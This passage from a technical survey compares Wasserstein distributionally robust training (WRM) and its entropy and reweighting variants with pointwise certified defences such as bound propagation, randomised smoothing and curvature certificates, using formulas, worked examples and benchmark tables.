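The experiments trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit collections. The table shows average accuracy with $\gamma=1$.

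| Test set | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Accuracy rose on the three datasets that differ most from MNIST and fell slightly on USPS, which resembles it. But varying $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$ had no clear effect. With four rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no steady trend. The number of rounds seems to matter more than $\gamma$.

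Volpi and colleagues also found that penalizing distance in feature space did better than penalizing distance in pixel space at $\gamma=10^4$. The comparison is uneven because the same $\gamma$ can permit very different perturbations in the two spaces. In pixel space, a gradient of norm 1 would move an image by only about 0.0001 at this $\gamma$.

In a second experiment, networks labelled every pixel in simulated street scenes. The method improved networks trained on highway scenes in all 50 combinations of training weather and test scene, but it made those trained on a New York-like city in spring worse in nine of ten test scenes. The method can help with unfamiliar conditions, but no theorem predicts which ones.

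Distances between internal representations could also extend the penalty to text. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding, and the penalty could use $\gamma$ to weight how far an adversary moves these vectors. If the embeddings are fixed, the permitted moves include every replacement of one token by another, so a valid upper bound over all vectors also holds for real text of the same length. It doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens. The bound need not be exact at the achieved radius, because the worst vectors may not correspond to any tokens. A $\gamma$ high enough to make the inner problem concave might also keep every perturbation shorter than the distance between two tokens, and training would then include nothing resembling a real substitution.

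### Adding entropy

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add an entropy term to the transport cost, which favours plans that spread each data point's probability over many places. Instead of looking for one worst input, the penalised version averages over inputs around the data point. With squared Euclidean cost and a temperature $h>0$ that sets the amount of spreading, the robust surrogate becomes, up to a constant,

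$$h\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(x,\,\frac{h}{2\gamma}I)}\big[e^{\ell(\theta;z,y)/h}\big].$$

The exponential gives most weight to inputs with high loss, and as $h$ shrinks to zero the formula approaches WRM's surrogate. The worst-case density around $x$ is proportional to $\exp\{(\ell(\theta;z,y)-\gamma\|z-x\|^2)/h\}$. In the earlier example with loss $z^2/2$, a data point at 1 and $\gamma=2$, this density is normal with mean 4/3 and variance $h/3$, whereas WRM's adversary would put all the probability at 4/3.

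One can estimate the expectation by drawing random inputs, so the method needs no inner maximisation. The logarithm biases the resulting gradients, but Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that needs nearly as few samples as ordinary training, for smooth and nonsmooth losses. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes that the best rates for this approach require a bounded loss, and instead samples the worst-case density with Langevin dynamics:

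$$z\;\leftarrow\;z+s\big(\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z,y)-2\gamma(z-x)\big)+\sqrt{2sh}\,\xi,$$

where $s$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is WRM's gradient ascent.

In the earlier example with loss $1-\cos z$ and $\gamma=0.3$, where plain ascent never leaves the data point, the noise pushes the point towards one of the two peaks. Wang proves convergence to a near-stationary point without strong concavity. Reducing the gradient to size $r$ takes on the order of $1/r^6$ gradient evaluations, or $1/r^4$ steps for a faster version whose analysis assumes infinitely many sampling points. (He also identifies a flaw in the convergence proof of Xu and Zhu, whose sampling method is similar.)

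Instead of concavity, the proof assumes that the loss gradient is Lipschitz in the input and that the worst-case density satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which controls how fast the sampler approaches that density. If the density has several peaks, the constant in this inequality can be very poor. The time to cross between peaks grows roughly as $e^{H/h}$, where $H$ is the depth of the valley between them. In the cosine example $H$ is 0.26, so at $h=0.01$ the factor is about 200 billion. That example is symmetric, so the sampler doesn't need to cross, but if one peak were higher, the sampler could miss it throughout training. Raising $h$ makes the adversary less extreme, which speeds up the search.

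Entropy also changes which distributions a bound covers. Only distributions with a density have a finite Sinkhorn discrepancy from the data, so the bound doesn't cover the original dataset or any finite collection of altered images. The entropy-based surrogate can be above or below WRM's, depending on the curvature of the loss, so it can't simply replace WRM's surrogate in a certificate for a Wasserstein radius.

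### Letting the adversary reweight examples

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, let the adversary change the weights of the training examples before moving them. Their method, ARMOR, charges for the reweighting with a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler and for the movement with a transport cost. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case loss within a combined budget of $\rho$ is

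$$\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)/\gamma}\Big)\Big\}.$$

This formula differs from WRM's dual only in how it averages over data points. The adversary weights each point in proportion to $e^{\phi_\gamma/\gamma}$. In the earlier example with data at 1 and 3 and $\gamma=2$, the surrogates are 2/3 and 6, so the second point's weight rises from 50% to 93.5%. The worst-case average loss is 7.54 at a combined budget of 1.39. Other divergences add one more number to optimise, and some temporarily give zero weight to examples with low enough surrogates.

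Reweighting also lets the adversary change the label proportions, which WRM's usual transport cost forbids. In the earlier example with slightly too few 3s in the sample, correcting the proportion adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.000006. The combined distance between the sample and the population can then be finite, and Birrell and Shen's finite-sample bounds cover this kind of shift. Since the adversary need not reweight, the formula still bounds the loss over every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$.

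The divergence makes the best weights easy to compute but does not simplify the search for perturbed inputs. The formula still contains $\phi_\gamma$, so a certificate based on it would have the same difficulty as WRM's.

Birrell and Ebrahimi test the method only with attacks. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, TRADES with reweighting reached 51.8% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for TRADES alone and 49.9% for the adaptive-penalty version. Its clean accuracy was 80.8%, the same as for TRADES alone but below the adaptive-penalty version's 84.4%.

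They took most of the figures for competing methods from Bui and colleagues. When they reran the adaptive-penalty version of PGD training, its AutoAttack accuracy was 48.4% and its clean accuracy was 81.7%, compared with the published 44.8% and 86.4%. The 3.6-point difference in AutoAttack accuracy is larger than any gain they report from adding reweighting to an adaptive-penalty method. In the one comparison where they ran both versions, reweighting raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.4% to 48.6%.

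## How do the guarantees compare with those of other certified defences?

WRM's certificate is a distributional guarantee, but most other certified defences give pointwise guarantees for single inputs. Papers on these methods report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test inputs that the classifier provably gets right under every perturbation of size up to $r$. This is a lower bound on test accuracy under any attack limited to that radius.

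### Certifying one input at a time

Bound propagation follows a whole region of inputs through the network. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the inputs to the first layer lie in known intervals. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns intervals with centres $m$ and half-widths $r$ into intervals with centres $Wm+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces negative endpoints with zero. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

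These intervals are often too wide because they ignore how neurons vary together. If two neurons both equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only places it between $-1$ and 1. Convex relaxations keep more of this dependence. When a ReLU's input $x$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, they replace the ReLU's graph with the triangle between that graph and the line $u(x-l)/(u-l)$. A linear programme, or a faster method that carries linear bounds from layer to layer, then gives a lower limit on the gap between two scores. This limit is valid for any weights, but it gets looser as the network gets deeper.

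Certifying a Lipschitz-constrained network requires only a bound $K$ on how fast its score vector changes with the input. The gap between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2K$ per unit of distance, so an input whose top two scores differ by $m$ keeps its label within a Euclidean radius of $m/(\sqrt2K)$. Training keeps $K$ small by limiting the spectral norm of each layer. The guarantee also covers ReLU networks, because it doesn't require a limit on how fast the slope changes.

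The same $K$ also gives a guarantee against shifts in the data distribution. Cross-entropy changes by at most $\sqrt2$ per unit of change in the scores, so a shift of Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ raises the average loss by at most $\sqrt2K\varepsilon$. Chu shows that such a bound holds for every Wasserstein order. Unlike WRM's certificate at a fixed $\gamma$, the resulting bound on the average loss equals the ordinary loss when $\varepsilon=0$.

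Randomised smoothing changes the classifier itself. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and returns the label that the original network predicts most often. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on that label's probability and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Cohen and co-authors proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction stays the same within a Euclidean radius of

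$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the input by $r$ shifts the noise by $r$. Among all networks with the same $p_A$, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and for that network the probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. The rival label's probability rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$, and the two meet at $r=R$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

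The formula assumes nothing about the network, but sampling limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993, which gives $R=3.8\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but eventually lowers clean accuracy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) adds that some decision regions, such as those inside a narrow cone, shrink as $\sigma$ grows, which makes accuracy uneven across classes. The radius is also Euclidean. If all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only up to about 3/255 per value.

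### WRM's penalty applied to one image

Singla and Feizi's *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* is the closest relative of WRM among the pointwise methods. Let $h(x)$ be a rival label's score minus the correct label's score. It is negative at a correctly classified input $x_0$ and at least zero wherever the rival wins. Using $h$ as the loss in WRM's surrogate gives

$$\phi_\gamma=\max_x\{h(x)-\gamma\|x-x_0\|^2\}.$$

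At any input where the rival wins, $h$ is at least zero, so $-\gamma\|x-x_0\|^2\le\phi_\gamma$. If $\phi_\gamma$ is negative, every such input therefore satisfies

$$\|x-x_0\|^2\ge\frac{-\phi_\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

If $h$ has curvature of at most $L$, the maximisation problem is concave for any $\gamma>L/2$, so gradient ascent can find $\phi_\gamma$. The smallest radius over all the wrong labels then gives a pointwise guarantee.

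Suppose $h(x)=-1.5+x+x^2/2$ and $x_0=0$, so the nearest error is at $x=1$. At $\gamma=2$ the surrogate is $-4/3$ and the certified radius is 0.82. At $\gamma=1$ the surrogate is $-1$ and the radius is exactly 1. Singla and Feizi prove that the radius is exact whenever the maximiser lies on the decision boundary, as it does at $\gamma=1$. The curvature of $h$ is 1, but if the best provable upper bound on it were 4, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 2 and the certified radius would be below 0.82.

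WRM's own loss also gives pointwise guarantees. A misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so the squared distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point is at least $(0.693-\phi_\gamma)/\gamma$. But the cross-entropy surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ is never negative, so the certified radius stays below $\sqrt{1.39/L}$ in the provably tractable regime. For the MNIST network, with a curvature bound $L$ of 1.97 million, this limit is 0.0008. Score differences avoid the limit because they can be negative.

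Singla and Feizi trained networks with their curvature penalty and found the exact distance to the boundary for 44.17% of MNIST test digits on a two-layer network, 22.59% on a three-layer network and 19.53% on a four-layer network. Without the penalty, the figures were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%. They also compared their method with COAP and CROWN-IBP, two ways of training networks for bound propagation. The table gives accuracies on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, comparing their method at each depth with whichever of the two had the higher certified accuracy.

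| Layers | Curvature method: clean | Curvature method: certified | Best rival: clean | Best rival: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

These 2020 results cover small, fully connected networks and are weak evidence of the best accuracies possible today. By default, Singla and Feizi also certify only against the label with the second-highest score. A smaller perturbation might change the prediction to another label, so the certified figures could be too high.

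Whether the curvature certificate gives larger radii than bound propagation depends on how the network is trained. For a four-layer sigmoid network trained normally, the mean radius was 0.195 with CROWN, a bound-propagation certificate, and 0.005 with the curvature certificate. With a small curvature penalty in training, the mean radius was 0.41 with CROWN and 1.05 with the curvature certificate.

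### Adding noise to avoid the smoothness condition

Yang and colleagues combine WRM's certificate with randomised smoothing. Averaging a bounded loss over Gaussian noise limits the averaged loss's curvature to a known $L$, even for ReLU networks, so WRM's duality applies to it.

However, they count the noise as part of the transport, and their printed bound can fail when $\rho$ is below $d\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the noise in $d$ dimensions. Suppose the population is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. An adversary who moves every input to the centre before the noise is added reproduces the population, at distance zero. If the loss is 1 everywhere, the worst case is 1, but the bound is $1+\gamma(\rho-d\sigma^2)$, which is lower. The proof assumes the noise is independent of the original input, which need not be true under the optimal transport plan.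 Measuring the distance before adding the noise fixes the problem, because the bound then follows from weak duality for the loss averaged over the noise.

Yang and colleagues also prove that their bound is never higher than WRM's at the same $\rho$. The proof assumes the penalised loss is already concave without the noise, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. Their experiments also fall outside the conditions their theory requires, because at $\sigma=0.1$ and $\gamma=5$, the largest $\gamma$ they used, the curvature condition holds only if the loss never exceeds 0.05.

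Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use noise to bound accuracy directly. Their classifier adds noise to each input once and returns the network's prediction. If the original and shifted distributions are within order-1 Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, the accuracy of this classifier changes by at most

$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

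for Gaussian noise. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, this is 0.197, so 90% accuracy can't fall below about 70%.

The proof pairs each original input with its shifted version. If the two are a distance $t$ apart, their noisy versions overlap enough that the chance of a correct prediction differs by at most $\psi(t)$. Since $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi(t)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. The proof uses no property of the network. Because the radius is measured in Wasserstein distance of order 1, this guarantee covers more kinds of shift than WRM's. However, it requires noise on every input, and with less noise the bound weakens faster as the shift grows.

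Kumar and colleagues add the noise to the settings of a colour transformation (colour balance, hue, brightness or saturation) instead of to the pixels, and they measure distance by how far those settings change. A colour change that is very large in pixel distance can then be a small shift. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was often higher than an undefended network's accuracy under random shifts of the same size. Adversarially chosen shifts could have lowered the undefended network's accuracy further.

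### Reweighting in place of movement

Weber and colleagues require only a bounded loss. For the error rate, their certificate has a simple form. If the network's error rate is $e$ and the Hellinger distance is at most $\rho$, the shifted error rate is at most

$$e+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{(2-\rho^2)\,e(1-e)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e),$$

provided that $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt e$. An error rate of 5% can rise to 12.9% at $\rho=0.1$. For comparison, changing two equally common classes to proportions of 64% and 36% is a shift of that size.

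One test of the bound uses MNIST digits whose colour reveals which of two groups they belong to. The classifier learns the colour, so it makes no errors on the training distribution but fails when the colours are swapped. Replacing 10% of the data with swapped digits gives a Hellinger distance of 0.23, and the resulting bound on the error rate is exactly 10%. With a margin for sampling error, the method also gives informative bounds for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for large language models on text classification.

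Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger bound with WRM's bound. They used synthetic data from a mixture of Gaussians, small ELU networks and a bounded, smooth loss. They moved the whole distribution by a fixed vector, so the Hellinger and Wasserstein distances were both known for each shift. WRM's bound quickly became uninformative as the shift grew. It also became looser for wider and deeper networks, as did a Lipschitz bound, while the Hellinger bound barely changed.

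This comparison favours the Hellinger distance, because a shifted Gaussian still overlaps the original, which a set of slightly altered photographs may not.

### Concave certificates

Chu avoids both curvature and noise by looking at how much the loss can rise within a given distance. For a data point $z$, the growth function is

$$\Delta(z,t)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(\theta;z')-\ell(\theta;z):d(z',z)\le t\}.$$

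Let $\Delta^{\max}(t)$ be its largest value over the data points, and let $C$ be the least concave majorant of $\Delta^{\max}(u^{1/p})$, meaning the lowest concave function of $u$ that never falls below it. A shift of order-$p$ distance $\varepsilon$ raises the average loss by at most $C(\varepsilon^p)$. The proof uses the same averaging step as Kumar and colleagues' theorem, with $C$ in place of $\psi$.

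In the earlier example where the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 2, the growth function at order 2 jumps at $u=4$. Its least concave majorant rises in a straight line from 0 at $u=0$ to 1 at $u=4$, then stays flat. At $\varepsilon=1$ the majorant equals 1/4, the exact worst case, although the loss has no gradient at the jump.

With one data point, the concave certificate equals the duality formula with the best $\gamma$, even if that $\gamma$ is too small for the tractable regime. For the loss $1-\cos z$ with a data point at 0, the exact certificate at a squared distance of $\pi^2$ is therefore 2, while WRM's certificate within that regime is 4.9.

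With several data points, WRM's bound can be tighter than Chu's concave certificate, which applies the largest growth in loss at any data point to all of them. For the loss $z^2/2$ with data at 1 and 3, the worst-case average loss at $\rho=5/9$ is 4.44. WRM's certificate equals this value at $\gamma=2$, while Chu's is 5.01. Chu also gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the gap between the two bounds is the most by which the certificate can overestimate that loss.

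Computing a growth function exactly is as hard as finding the worst perturbation. For deep networks, Chu replaces it with an adversarial score, a concave function $F(t)$ that bounds how far a layer's output can move when any input to that layer moves by $t$. If two successive layers have scores $F_1$ and $F_2$, their combined score is $F_2(F_1(t))$. This gives a valid bound from the weights alone, but a looser one, because it covers every input and assumes that the perturbation is the worst possible for each layer separately.

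The score improves on a Lipschitz bound only for some layers. In the max norm, a tanh layer has the score $2\tanh(t/2)$, which is 1.93 at $t=4$, where the Lipschitz bound is 4. For ReLUs, linear layers and cross-entropy, the score equals the Lipschitz bound, so the layer-by-layer version gives an ordinary ReLU classifier no improvement over a Lipschitz bound.

Chu tested the score on a tanh network with two layers of 16 neurons, which predicted travel times from 1,000 locations to the centre of Madrid. The score was tighter than the Lipschitz bound and steadier during training than the gradient approximation. The paper doesn't compare its certificate with WRM's.

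The growth function also limits how much an adversary adds to Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of losses can fit random signs. At attack size $\varepsilon$, the adversarial and ordinary complexities differ by at most the average growth, $\frac1n\sum_i\Delta(z_i,\varepsilon)$, maximised over all permitted parameters. For a deep network, a bound on this growth includes the product of the layers' norms but no separate factor for width or depth. That product can still be large. For example, it is about 9,400 for 96 layers with norms of 1.1. At a fixed attack size, the bound also doesn't generally shrink as the sample grows.

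A second result bounds the gap between training loss and population loss by the largest concave certificate in the class. The radius must cover the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population, so it shrinks at the slow rate discussed earlier. For a model the size of GPT-3 and a billion examples, Chu puts the factor $n^{-1/m}$ at 0.998.

In a separate MNIST experiment with 1,000 training images, making adversarially trained networks wider or deeper didn't greatly increase the gap between training and test accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't test whether the numerical bounds are tight.

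### Coverage and cost

| Method | What it bounds | Perturbations covered | Condition on the network | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRM | Average loss | Order-2 shifts | Curvature bound | Gradient ascent per input; MNIST |
| Bound propagation | One input's label | Fixed limit per input | Known layers and weights | One pass with bounds, or a linear programme; small MNIST networks in the 2020 comparison |
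| Lipschitz bound | One input's label, or average loss | Fixed Euclidean limit, or shifts of any order | Slope bound | One ordinary pass per input |
| Randomised smoothing | One input's smoothed label | Fixed Euclidean limit | None | Often thousands of noisy passes per input; ImageNet |
| Singla and Feizi | One input's label | Fixed Euclidean limit | Curvature bound | One concave search per wrong label and $\gamma$; mainly MNIST |
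| Kumar and colleagues | Average accuracy | Order-1 shifts | None | One noisy pass per input; CIFAR-10 |
| Weber and colleagues | Average loss or error | Reweighting of existing inputs | None, if the loss is bounded | One ordinary pass per input; ImageNet |
| Chu, for deep networks | Average loss | Shifts of any order | Growth bound for each layer | Calculation from the weights; two layers of 16 neurons |

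Pointwise certificates can also bound errors under an average budget. Suppose a method certifies a share $a$ of the test images at Euclidean radius $r$. An adversary has to spend at least $r^2$ on each of these images to cause an error, so with an average squared budget of $\rho$ the error rate is at most

$$1-a+\frac{\rho}{r^2}.$$

If 90% of images have a certified radius of 1, the error rate is at most 35% under a budget of 0.25. Putting each image's own radius into the knapsack formula that Le and colleagues use for attacks can lower this bound. With randomised smoothing, the bound applies to the smoothed classifier and holds only with the chosen confidence.

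At the same budget, WRM's error bound can be below 100% in the provably tractable regime only if the curvature bound is below about 5.5. For Sinha and colleagues' most heavily penalised MNIST network, the curvature bound is 804.
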